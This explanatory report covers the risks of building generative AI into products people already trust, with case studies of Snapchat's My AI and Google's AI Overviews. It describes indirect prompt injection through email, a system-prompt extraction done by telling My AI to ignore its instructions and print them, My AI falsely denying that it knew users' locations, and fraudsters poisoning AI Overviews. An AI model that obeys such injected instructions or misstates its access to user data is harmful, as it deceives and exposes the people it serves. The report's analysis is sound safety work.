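# Assessing the risk of adding generative AI to a product people already trust

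## What changes when a model is built into a product people already use

Generative AI models, which produce text, images or computer code on request, reach the public in two ways. In a standalone release, a company offers a model through its own app, website or programming interface, and people choose to go there. ChatGPT began this way. In an integration, a company adds the model to a host product that people already use, such as a search engine, messaging app, office suite or social network, and they come across it while doing something else. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) examined 32 generative AI products that ask users for feedback. Ten were dedicated tools, and the other 22 were features inside services such as Google Search, WhatsApp, Reddit and eBay. The researchers picked the products for variety, so the split does not measure the market, but it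 gives an idea of how many kinds of service now include a model.

### Why testing the model is not enough

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. A host product differs even more from a model alone, because it had users, data and a purpose before the model was added.

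Researchers disagree about how much this matters for safety. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that most questions about misuse have no answer until someone specifies the context. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email that mentions a deadline and asks the reader to open a link. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write ordinary emails too. They allow exceptions, such as sexual abuse imagery of children, which is harmful however it is used. They also say that the argument applies less strongly to accidents, and they exclude over-reliance on flawed answers from it. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but objects to the blanket claim,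 since some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. The reply seems the better guide for integrations, because how often a medical answer is wrong depends heavily on the model, while the product mostly determines who reads that answer and what they do next.

Safety engineers assess a self-driving car against particular roads and speed limits. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety and contrasts it with work on the most advanced AI models, which mostly concerns "upstream" dangers that aren't specific to any one application, such as instructions for making bombs. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further, repeating safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view that claims about the safety of software mean nothing without the context in which it runs.

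Search engines, coding assistants and advertising systems surround a model with much other software, and *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) warns that tests before launch may leave that software out. The assessment can also become outdated. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists model updates that the owner of the surrounding system does not control as one of the things that disrupt traditional safety arguments.

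An assessment starts with a threat model, which describes what could be harmed, who or what could harm it, and how. In the risk assessment itself, the company estimates how likely and how bad each harm would be, and decides what to do about it. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the company has applied its safeguards, a definition with nearly the same wording as the one in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency.

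A combination risk, which some writers call an emergent risk, arises only when a model is built into a host product. For example, suppose a chatbot follows any instructions in the text it receives. This is close to what the user wants as long as the user writes all of that text. A mail program can safely display a stranger's instructions because it doesn't carry them out. But if the chatbot is built into the mail program, a stranger can give it instructions by sending an email, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Separate tests of the chatbot and the mail program could both find no problems.

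### What the host adds

Building generative AI into an existing product exposes it to people who never went looking for it. In June and July 2025 the pollster YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025). In the previous week, 34% had used a generative AI system such as ChatGPT, but 54% recalled seeing an AI-generated answer to one of their searches. Weekly use of generative AI was 59% among people aged 18 to 24 and 20% among those over 54, but the age gap was minimal for Copilot, Meta AI and Grok. The Institute thinks this is probably because they are built into widely used products. The threat model for an integration therefore has to include children, people who have never heard that chatbots make things up, and people who dislike the feature and would never have signed up for it. Some users also can't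 opt out. *Imposing AI* (2025) reports that the sports app Strava introduced AI comments on users' activities without a way to turn them off.

The host product also holds private data. A chatbot on its own website receives mainly what people type or upload, whereas a mail service has years of correspondence, much of it written by other people who did not consent. Adding a model creates new ways for this data to leak and new confusion about who may use which data. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) collects complaints from social media. In one, a user had just found out that, as they understood it, an email feature required letting the provider train language models on every message, and that the setting was on by default. The user may have misread the terms, but they still learned of the arrangement only after it had begun.

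Building a model into a product can also give it permission to act. When a chatbot gives bad advice, a person still has to carry it out and may notice the mistake first. An assistant that can send mail, delete files or place orders can act on a mistake without that check. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this shift across many kinds of threat and finds that the access an attacker needs, the system's autonomy and the scope of possible harm all change once a model works through tools.

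Much of what a host product feeds to a model comes from outsiders, through web pages, incoming mail and other people's posts. Some of it is wrong, some is a joke, and some comes from people who want to steer the output. A standalone chat app also takes in such material once it can search the web, but a mail client or search engine does so routinely.

A social network or messaging app is also a distribution channel. Someone who makes a degrading picture in a standalone image generator has to post it elsewhere to find an audience. Inside a social network, they can share it immediately, and the network's ranking system may show it to more people. Scale also matters when no one intends harm. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) compares one bad driver with a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all make the same unsafe choice because they share a fault.

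Last, users already trust the host product. They have reasons to trust a search engine they have relied on for twenty years, or office software their employer chose. Those reasons are based on the old functions, and at launch it is still unclear whether they apply to the new one.

### How a host can lower the risk

Building a model into a product does not always make it more dangerous, because the product can confine the model to a narrow task. A general chatbot can't do this and remain general. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an engineer's essay, describes an extreme case, a program that looks at a picture and can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". That program can do little harm, however capable the model inside it is. Real features fall between this program and a general chatbot. A button that shortens a paragraph can go wrong in far fewer ways than an open text box in the same document,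 though it can still reverse a sentence's meaning by dropping the word "not".

Hosts often also know who their users are. *Command A* (2025), from the AI company Cohere, explains that when people run its model outside the company, Cohere does not control the standing instructions or the setting, so it trains in a general core of safe behaviour. When it deploys the model for a business partner, it can offer a choice of modes, including a strict one that blocks sensitive topics entirely. An office suite has further protections before a model is added, chiefly access controls that determine who may open which file. If those controls are set correctly, an assistant that follows them will not reveal payroll files to an intern.

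Logs and abuse teams help catch misuse after it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier to detect malicious use in retrospect than to build refusal into a model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of queries from one account instead of judging each alone, and can treat an actual attack as evidence of intent. The threat of losing the account may also deter some people. A standalone service can do this too, but a host usually has a longer history on each account, and a user has more to lose with a ten-year-old mailbox than with a new chatbot login. The host may also run the service where the harm would arrive. Mail services, for example, already use email scanners and lists of malicious links, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend as defences against phishing. It is harder to say how well the monitoring works, because developers disclosed so little that Narayanan and Kapoor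 found little reliable evidence in 2024.

### Trust transfer and over-reliance

Research on trust transfer began with online shops. *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction* (Stewart and Zhang, 2002), a study of hypertext links, defines it as basing initial trust in something unknown on its relationship with something already trusted. *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web* (Stewart, 2003) reports the experiment that established the effect on the web. A link from one site to another made people more likely to believe that the two organisations did business together and resembled each other. Those beliefs raised trust in the linked site, which raised the intention to buy.

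In a pretest with 114 people, Stewart and Zhang found that the perceived business relationship affected trust, while perceived similarity had no reliable effect. The pretest also suggested that labelling a link as a partner's implied a closer tie than labelling it as an advertisement, but later research found that the label had no effect.

A generative AI feature built into an existing product has the same logo and login, and often appears on the same page. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) argues that trust in generative AI depends partly on the infrastructure and devices that deliver it. Older work on automation suggests how this could happen without users thinking about it. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, uses "functional specificity" for the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between the parts of a system. When it is low, people trust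 or distrust the system as a whole. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested this with 36 people who monitored two gauges during a simulated drone flight, each gauge with an automated aid of different reliability. Participants formed a single impression of the system instead of judging each aid separately. If users of a search engine do the same, they may trust an error-prone AI feature for some time because the search engine itself seldom errs.

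There is little direct evidence on embedded assistants, and it is mixed. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an assistant embedded in a Reddit page. Participants saw it perform either one function or three, with or without a short rationale. Three functions made the assistant seem more versatile, but neither the added functions nor the rationale reliably raised its perceived intelligence or any of three kinds of trust. Because every participant saw the assistant on Reddit, the experiment could not measure how Reddit itself affected their judgments.

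Brand seems to affect trust. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), a US survey by an employee of a commercial vendor, found that 60% of people who knew of Google's Gemini but did not use it still ranked it among their three most trusted assistants. For Claude, from the less familiar company Anthropic, the figure was 41%. But being built into a popular product does not guarantee use or trust. Meta AI, which appears inside WhatsApp and Instagram, was the main assistant of only 0.6% of respondents, and in the Reuters Institute survey 12% said they trusted it, against 29% for ChatGPT. These answers are about named assistants, however, and trust transfer may be strongest where people do not realize they are using one.

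Trust is an attitude, and it leads to harm only when people act on it. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and linked it to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew trusted a malfunctioning navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. They call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do.

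*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) counts both accepting a language model's wrong outputs and handing over decisions the model should not make as overreliance. It stresses that overreliance is usually unintentional and that people may rely on a system simply to save time. A useful working definition is acting on an output without the checking that its error rate calls for. People need to verify the dose of a medicine but not the running time of a film. Among the causes the paper identifies, the host controls the design of the system, such as whether it signals uncertainty or adds a moment of friction. The paper separates design from the model's fluent and confident style and from the user's limited time and expertise.

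*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) examines "cognitive surrender", the uncritical acceptance of an AI's answer in place of one's own reasoning. Some participants solved reasoning puzzles alone, while others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had programmed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw said that participants who opened the chat followed correct advice over 90% of the time and incorrect advice about 80% of the time. Accuracy was about 46% without help, 71% with correct advice and 31% with incorrect advice. The puzzles had low stakes and were not part of an existing product, so the 80% rate does not carry over to a search page. The small gap between the two follow rates should still worry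 a product team.

### Estimating harm from accidents

For accidents, a simple formula brings the model and the host together:

expected harm = uses × chance of a serious error per use × chance that the user acts on it × severity

The following figures are invented. They compare a standalone app with a search engine that uses the same model.

| | Standalone app | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a day | 10 million | 1 billion |
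| Seriously wrong | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong answers that users act on | 10% | 30% |
| Harmful uses a day | 10,000 | 3 million |

The search engine leads to 300 times as many harmful uses, even though the model is no worse there. Reach accounts for a factor of 100 and reliance for a factor of three. To get back to 10,000 harmful uses by improving the model alone, the company would have to cut the error rate from one answer in 100 to one in 30,000. It could instead show a generated answer for only one search in 100, which would leave 30,000 harmful uses, and then redesign the page so that people check the answers more often.

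The last row counts events without accounting for their severity. A wrong opening time and a wrong drug dose should not be averaged together, so a serious assessment runs the calculation separately for each kind of question and adds up the results. The third row must refer specifically to wrong answers, since people catch absurd errors more easily than plausible ones. The total also doesn't subtract existing harm, such as that from misleading ordinary search results. The decision to launch should depend on the marginal risk, which is the harm beyond what the product and its alternatives already cause. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for the same comparison when a company releases a model.

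### Attacks need a different question

The formula does not work when someone is trying to cause the error, because an attacker chooses inputs rather than sending a random sample. A model that mishandles one email in a million may mishandle the same crafted email every time, and the attacker needs only that email. The average error rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk from an attack.

Building a model into a product people already use can give attackers more to gain. Someone who tricks a standalone chatbot into ignoring its rules gets, in the simplest case, some forbidden text on their own screen. The same trick could expose another person's files if the assistant is in an office suite, or reach an audience of millions if it is in a social network. Far more people will therefore try to find the weakness, even if the model itself is no different. The threat model has to record whose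 data the assistant can reach, whose text it takes in, what it can do before a person confirms, and who will see the result. It also has to account for attackers getting better. In the cases Zhang and colleagues examined, companies repeatedly deployed new capabilities, and opened new routes of attack, faster than defences caught up.

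## Snapchat's My AI: a chatbot in a messaging app used by teenagers

Snapchat is a messaging app known for photos and texts that disappear after the recipient sees them. In January 2023 its owner, Snap, began to consider adding generative AI. On 27 February it launched My AI, a chatbot inside the app, for paying Snapchat+ subscribers, and on 19 April it made My AI available to all users in the UK. These dates come from *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), which closed an investigation by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). My AI was the first generative AI in a major messaging platform in the UK, where Snapchat had 21 million monthly users.

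My AI used OpenAI's GPT. Snap wrote the model's instructions and chose what to send with each message: the user's earlier messages to My AI, whether the user's stated age was between 13 and 17, and the user's city, if they had shared their location with Snapchat. Snap checked the model's output against a list of terms and showed an error message if it found a match. Some queries led to vetted information and self-help resources instead.

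### A chatbot among friends

Snap pinned My AI to the top of the chat tab. *Snapchat is getting into the AI game with an OpenAI/GPT-powered chatbot* (Papachristou, 2023) reported that people could talk to it there as they would to friends. Only subscribers could remove it, so everyone else had to keep a feature they had never asked for.

Snap's launch post, *Say Hi to My AI* (2023), warned that My AI made things up, that people could trick it into saying almost anything, and that Snap would store the conversations. It asked users not to tell the chatbot secrets or rely on it for advice. But the design encouraged users to trust it. Snap described My AI as an "AI best friend" in an internal document that the ICO used as a source. People trust a list of chats because they know who is in it, and a warning in a blog post does little to change that habit. Snap also kept messages to My AI until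 the user deleted them or closed the account, even though the app's main attraction was that messages vanish.

My AI's best-documented fault was telling users it didn't know their location when it had that information. David An, a software developer and mathematics student, got the chatbot to reveal its instructions by asking it to ignore them and then print them. *Snap's 'My AI' chatbot tells users it doesn't know their location* (Kahn and Robison, 2023) reports that the instructions included the user's city and told the model not to mention it unless it was particularly relevant. When An asked whether it knew where he was, My AI replied that it had no access to his location. Other users posted screenshots in which it denied knowing their location and then named the nearest McDonald's, and the two reporters got similar results.

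A Snap spokesperson replied that My AI could use location if the user had given Snapchat permission, and that it sometimes produced incorrect answers. Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, objected to calling this a lie, because a chatbot has no intent, but thought it reasonable to expect a straight answer about privacy settings. The instructions An extracted did not tell My AI to deny anything. The model probably turned "do not mention" into "do not have". This is a combination risk, because OpenAI's model had no location data until Snap supplied it and Snapchat's permission screen worked as intended, so testing either separately would have missed the problem.

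### Who used it first

In 2024 Snap told the ICO that about 14.5% of Snapchat's daily users in the UK were aged 13 to 17. That age group made up about 35.5% of My AI's daily users between 1 March and 18 April 2023, when only subscribers had it, and about 13% of its monthly users in April, when it was released to everyone. Daily and monthly figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Companies often release a new feature to a small group first to find problems before most people use it. Snap chose its subscribers because they were its most engaged users, but this trial group was much younger than Snapchat's users as a whole.

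Teenagers had been using My AI for five weeks when Snap published what it had learned from the trial. *Early Learnings from My AI and New Safety Enhancements* (2023), dated 4 April, reported that people had been trying to trick the chatbot into responses that broke its rules. By then Snap had introduced a new age signal and was adding OpenAI's moderation technology, which would let Snap suspend users who misused My AI.

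### What a DPIA must contain

The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment, or DPIA, when a company's use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The law singles out new technologies as a reason to expect such a risk. The company must complete the assessment before it starts to use the data. Under Article 35 the DPIA must contain at least:

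- a systematic description of what the company will do with the data, and for what purposes;
- an assessment of whether this is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
- the measures the company plans to take against those risks.

The ICO's guidance recommends a grid for the third item. The company rates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and uses the grid to find the overall level of risk. It then records how far each safeguard lowers that level. In a 2019 case against South Wales Police, the High Court described the standard as "reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration", so a company can comply even if its assessment turns out to be wrong.

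Article 36 also requires a company to consult the ICO before it starts processing data if the DPIA indicates a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller". This could mean the risk before any safeguards, but in the Snap case the ICO applied it to the risk remaining after them. On that reading, a company that considers its own safeguards effective does not have to consult the ICO.

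### Five assessments in nine months

Snap completed its first DPIA on 24 February 2023, three days before the launch, and its second on 13 April, six days before it released My AI to all UK users. It had asked the ICO for a meeting in March, with My AI on the draft agenda, but the meeting took place on 20 April, the day after the wider release. The ICO then asked to see the DPIA. Snap declined at first, calling it a "live document", and the ICO issued a formal demand on 19 May. Snap dated its third version the same day and its fourth a week later.

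These four versions had similar weaknesses. Snap rated the likelihood and severity of each risk in a table, using single words and giving no reasons. It wrote that the risks would be "compounded" for users aged 13 to 17, but the first two versions listed no extra measures for them. The second version came nine days after Snap publicly announced the new age signal, so the people writing the assessment and the people changing the product do not seem to have coordinated.

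The first three versions of the document cited a notice, shown to people when they first opened My AI, that told them not to share confidential or sensitive information. While still revising the document, Snap removed this instruction from the notice and left it on a support page, without explaining why. Snap's logs from that spring showed users giving My AI the kinds of personal data that the law protects most strictly, such as their ethnic origin and sexual orientation.

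On 6 October 2023 the ICO announced its provisional view in *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023). The Information Commissioner, John Edwards, described "a worrying failure" by Snap to assess the risks to children and other users before launch. The provisional findings covered all four parts of Article 35. They included that Snap had not explained how it used conversations for advertising, or considered how a chatbot might change what people disclosed compared with a search box. A final notice could have made Snap stop using UK users' data for My AI, and so withdraw the chatbot from the UK, until Snap had revised the DPIA and the ICO had confirmed in writing that it complied.

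The ICO also provisionally found a breach of Article 36, because Snap had recorded the residual risk to teenagers as "high" and "accepted" in all four versions of its DPIA but had not consulted the regulator. Snap replied that the "high" rating was a clerical error. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive said that meetings between 22 and 24 February had settled on "medium", that the first DPIA recorded this wrongly, and that the mistake was copied unnoticed into later versions. The ICO accepted this explanation, though it noted some inconsistency in Snap's account and that so important an error had survived four rounds of a process Snap called rigorous. If the explanation is right, apparently nobody was using the DPIA closely enough to notice that its most important line, the rating for children, was wrong.

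Snap sent the ICO a fifth DPIA on 22 November 2023. It traced step by step what Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft, which supplied advertisements for My AI's replies, did with each kind of message. It contained user numbers, storage periods and a comparison between My AI and older search services. Snap now gave reasons for its ratings, described alternative safeguards and explained why it had rejected them, and went through all 15 principles of the ICO's code on services for children. For teenagers it listed specific measures:

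- Snap took the lower of the user's stated age and the age it inferred, and instructed the model to respond accordingly;
- the first-use notice advised teenagers to ask an adult if they were unsure about an answer;
- parents could see whether their child was talking to My AI, and later could switch it off;
- My AI would refuse to write essays, to make it less useful for cheating at school.

In its decision of 21 May 2024 the ICO found that the fifth DPIA complied with Article 35. This left no grounds for issuing the proposed notice, which would have ordered Snap to produce a compliant assessment. With the rating for teenagers corrected to "medium", the ICO also found no breach of Article 36. The Article 35 decision covers Snap's position as of 22 November 2023, almost nine months after launch. The ICO did not rule that the assessment Snap had at launch was adequate, and it made no findings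 on Snap's wider compliance with data protection law. In a statement that month the ICO (2024) called the investigation "a warning shot for industry". A penalty would have made the warning stronger, since a company could conclude from this case that it may launch first and finish the assessment when the regulator asks.

### The American referral

On 16 January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, referred a complaint about My AI to the Department of Justice. *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025) says the complaint concerned alleged risks and harms to young users. The investigation arose from a check on whether Snap was complying with a 2014 settlement over allegations that Snapchat deceived users about whether their messages disappeared. The FTC said it had reason to believe that Snap was breaking the law or was about to. A Snap spokesperson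 told ConsumerAffairs that the complaint was based on inaccuracies.

The complaint was not public, as the Los Angeles Times' *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users* (2025) reported. The agency's three Democratic commissioners voted for the referral, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025), and two commissioners objected. In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), one of the objectors refused to take part in what he called a "farcical closed meeting" and pointed out that the FTC normally keeps a referral secret until someone files the complaint in court. The referral is an allegation that only a court case could test, and it adds little to the evidence on My AI because the FTC did not explain which features it thought had harmed young people, or how.

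### Which risks came from the model

Snap listed seven risks in its fifth DPIA. The right-hand column below is a judgment about where each one mainly came from.

| Risk in Snap's fifth DPIA | Main source |
|---|---|
| Biased, harmful or misleading answers | The model |
| Users disclose sensitive facts about themselves | The role of a friend, and a text box that accepts anything |
| Someone gains unauthorised access to conversations | Storage by Snap and its suppliers |
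| Teenagers overshare, or rely on My AI for comfort and answers | The audience and the role of a friend |
| Non-subscribers think My AI uses their data even if they ignore it | The fixed place in the chat list |
| City-level location, combined with messages, identifies a user | Snapchat's location data |
| Conversations include facts about other people | The habit of talking about friends |

Only the first risk comes mainly from the model, partly because the table is based on an assessment of personal data, which will mostly turn up problems with personal data. The model's error rate also affects other rows, since a teenager who relies too much on My AI comes to less harm if its answers are good.

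Suppose OpenAI had offered the same model to the same teenagers only through its own website. Its answers would have been wrong just as often, and some teenagers would still have confided in it. But they would have had to look for it instead of finding it above their friends' messages, and it would not have received a location they had shared with Snapchat for other reasons. The website would also have lacked some protections. Snap could infer a user's age from its existing service and add My AI to its existing parental control page, while a new website would have had only the age that users typed in.

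Snap could easily have reduced several of the product's risks, without any progress in AI, by letting everyone remove the chatbot or leaving it out of the chat list until people asked for it. *My AI*, an assessment by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, still criticised the charge for opting out. It acknowledged the expanded parental controls but found that significant risks to teenagers remained.

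### What a DPIA leaves out

A DPIA can cover more than data protection. The ICO takes "rights and freedoms" to include the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights as well as privacy, and Snap's list of risks included loneliness and excessive reliance. Still, the duty to carry out a DPIA arises from the use of personal data, and most of the remedies address that use. Deleting a conversation after 30 days would protect a teenager's privacy, but it wouldn't help if they had already followed bad medical advice. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to consider wider harms from new functions, and hazard analysis methods start from the accident, whether or not it involves anyone's data.

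Article 35 also doesn't require a company to test its safeguards; the company can describe them and predict that they will lower the risk. Snap's main protection for teenagers was an instruction to the model to take their age into account. To measure its effect, someone would have to pose as a 14-year-old, ask My AI hundreds of questions about alcohol, sex and self-harm, and count the bad answers.

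The ICO mostly examined whether Snap had considered each issue, and avoided judging whether its conclusions were right. For example, Snap concluded that people would "if anything" be more tentative with My AI than with an ordinary search service. That is hard to reconcile with the logs of users disclosing sensitive facts, but the ICO made no finding on it. Snap's risk ratings also depend on judgment. Snap rated the chance of My AI showing teenagers unsuitable content as "probable" and the severity as "significant", and concluded that the risk before safeguards was "high". It gave sensitive data the same two ratings but concluded that the risk was "medium". Perhaps "probable" in the second case meant that people would probably share the data, not that harm would probably follow, but then the two ratings measure different things.

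### The regulators' letter of November 2026

Personal AI agents, assistants such as Meta's Muse that act on a person's behalf, raise the problem of timing again. On 16 November 2026 the ICO and the UK regulators for competition, finance and communications, which work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), published a joint letter to the Chancellor and other ministers. The DRCF (2026) describes the letter as an update on the regulators' work on these agents and a statement of what the regulators expect from firms that bring them to market.

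The regulators acknowledged that some firms had come to them early, but complained that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Loosemore (2026) quotes this passage in *Latest Agentic Score*, a blog post urging the government to be as firm about agents that use public services. Snap met the ICO the day after its full release, which the regulators would now consider too late. They are also asking for more than Article 36 requires, because the duty under that article depends on how a company rates its own risks.

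The letter creates no new legal duty. It followed the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October on how existing law applies to personal agents. A week after the letter, the FCA, the financial regulator, published its own expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

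## Google's AI Overviews and Apple's news summaries: generated text where users expect a source

A search result traditionally shows a page's title, its address and a short excerpt. A news alert shows a headline next to the icon of the newspaper or broadcaster that wrote it. In both cases the reader can see who is making the claim. Google added a language model that writes an answer above its search results, and Apple added one that condenses the alerts on an iPhone's lock screen.

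### How Google produces an overview

At its developer conference in May 2024, Google announced that it would show AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, after a year of testing an earlier version on volunteers. According to Google, more than 2 billion people were seeing overviews by July 2025. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites this figure in calling the feature arguably the most widely encountered use of generative AI.

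Google says it shows an overview only if it would add something to the ordinary results and Google has high confidence in the quality of the answer. If so, its ranking systems find relevant pages, and a customised version of its Gemini model writes a short text from them. Researchers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation. Google adds links to the pages and usually puts the overview at the top of the results. It argues that overviews are less likely to contain made-up information than answers from a chatbot that relies only on its training data.

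Google also says that overviews show only information "backed up by top web results". But Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that nearly 30% of the sites cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query, so a reader can't assume that the overview summarises the list below it.

Of 55,393 trending US queries run in March and April 2026, 13.7% produced an AI Overview. Among queries phrased as questions, 64.7% did. Google does not publish its rules for when overviews appear, but it seems more cautious about politics, where 7.5% of queries produced one, than about health, where 26.6% did.

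### Rocks, glue and the first two weeks

Soon after the launch, users posted screenshots of one overview that recommended eating a small rock every day and another that suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Google explained what had happened in *AI Overviews*, a blog post from the end of May 2024. Before the launch, the company had red-teamed the feature, checked its answers to samples of typical queries, and tried it on a proportion of live searches. But almost nobody had asked how many rocks to eat until the screenshots spread, so a sample of typical queries was unlikely to include the question.

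The advice about rocks came from a satirical article in The Onion that a geological software company had republished on its website. Hardly any serious pages discuss the subject, which Google calls a "data void", so the search system found the joke and the model summarised it. The advice about glue also came from a joke, posted on a forum.

This was a combination risk, created by putting generated summaries into search. A search engine can list an article from The Onion without misleading many people, because users see the publication's name and the absurd headline. A model could also summarise the article accurately if asked. The summary became misleading when Google presented it as the answer to a question, in a neutral voice and without the signs that the original was a joke.

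Google reported more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions, less use of satire as a source, and limits on posts by ordinary users where they might give misleading advice. It also stopped showing overviews for some kinds of query where they had not been helpful, and tightened the conditions for showing them on health queries. Most of these changes affect which pages the model draws on and when its answer appears, not the model itself.

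The post also makes two reassuring claims that are weaker than they look. Google found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. That figure counts harmful or obscene material and can leave out ordinary factual mistakes. Google also said that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the extracts it had long shown above its results, but it gave no accuracy rate for either.

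Fraudsters can also exploit data voids. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports the FBI's allegation that an Oregon man and an accomplice took $1.3 million from dozens of women, partly by manipulating overviews to support his claim to be a professional American football player. If the allegation is true, the sensible precaution of looking up a stranger made him more convincing.

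### How often the overviews are wrong

The New York Times had the AI company Oumi check 4,326 searches. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the overviews were right 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. After the upgrade, the share of correct answers that a reader could not verify from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%.

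Google said the study had "serious holes", and some of its objections are fair. Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI built from questions that at least one AI model had got wrong. As The Decoder points out, this raises the failure rate. Oumi also used an AI model to check the answers, and Google can return different overviews for the same query seconds apart.

The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) repeats Oumi's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate across all of them would give 51 million wrong answers. So Oumi seems to have assumed that every search produces an overview. If one in five did, the same error rate would give about 10 million wrong answers an hour. The true number is probably lower because ordinary questions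 are easier than SimpleQA's.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery measured whether overviews matched their sources. They used an AI model to split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compare each claim with the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims:

- 2.7% contradicted a cited page;
- 1.4% had conflicting support from different sources;
- 7.0% did not appear in the text the researchers had collected.

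Two people rechecked 100 of the verdicts, and their final labels matched 98. An average overview contained 13 claims, so one or two of them would lack support. Some of the 7.0% may have had support on YouTube, Facebook or Instagram, which the researchers did not read even though they were among the five most cited sites. The cited sites were more credible on average than the other results on the page, but credible sources did not reliably lead to faithful summaries, so choosing better sources would not be enough to fix the problem.

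These two audits measure different things. More than half of the correct answers in Oumi's second test were not supported by their links. An overview can also match its source and still be false, as the advice to eat rocks did, so that advice would have passed the test that Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used.

### Health questions

Neither audit provides much evidence on health. Half of the trending queries were about sport, and only 74 of the overviews answered health queries. The best-known evidence comes from a Guardian investigation published in January 2026, in which charities and medical specialists judged individual answers. One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food. The specialists said this was the opposite of the right advice, because patients who lose too much weight may not be able to tolerate treatment. Another gave normal ranges for liver blood tests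 without allowing for a patient's age, sex or ethnicity, so someone with serious liver disease could have concluded that they were well.

Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that the answers linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. It later said its own clinicians had found much of the information accurate. It nevertheless removed the overviews for two of the queries about liver tests, but The Guardian found that slightly different wording still produced them. The newspaper looked for bad answers rather than drawing a random sample, so the investigation gives no error rate. It does show that serious errors remained in a field where Google had announced extra protections 20 months earlier.

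The Guardian then looked at the disclaimer advising users to seek expert advice. In *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory reported that no warning appeared when people first saw medical advice. The disclaimer came below the overview, in smaller and lighter type. Google did not deny this, according to the version of the article in the Irish Examiner.

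Children also see AI Overviews. Common Sense Media, the non-profit that also assessed Snapchat's My AI, ran more than 2,600 searches from child accounts with Google's SafeSearch filter on. It rated the AI features in Search an "Unacceptable Risk", according to *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026). The problems included instructions for making deepfakes and poor handling of questions from people in a mental health crisis. Google disputes the findings. The researchers were looking for problems, so the rating does not show how often a child would run into them.

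Google now writes the answer itself, which may also matter legally. A company that lists someone else's false page can at least say that the words are not its own. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

### What people do after reading one

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records from 900 US adults who had agreed to install software that tracked the pages they visited. Pew took their 68,879 unique Google searches from March 2025, ran them again in April, and found that about 18% produced an AI Overview.

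| What the user did next | With an overview | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 1% is the most important figure for over-reliance, but it doesn't directly measure how many people check the answers. Someone might check by comparing the overview with the results below it or running another search, and many answers are not worth checking. Pew also recorded only the first three sources in each overview. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) also found a rate of about 1%, but it seems to use data from the same panel, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

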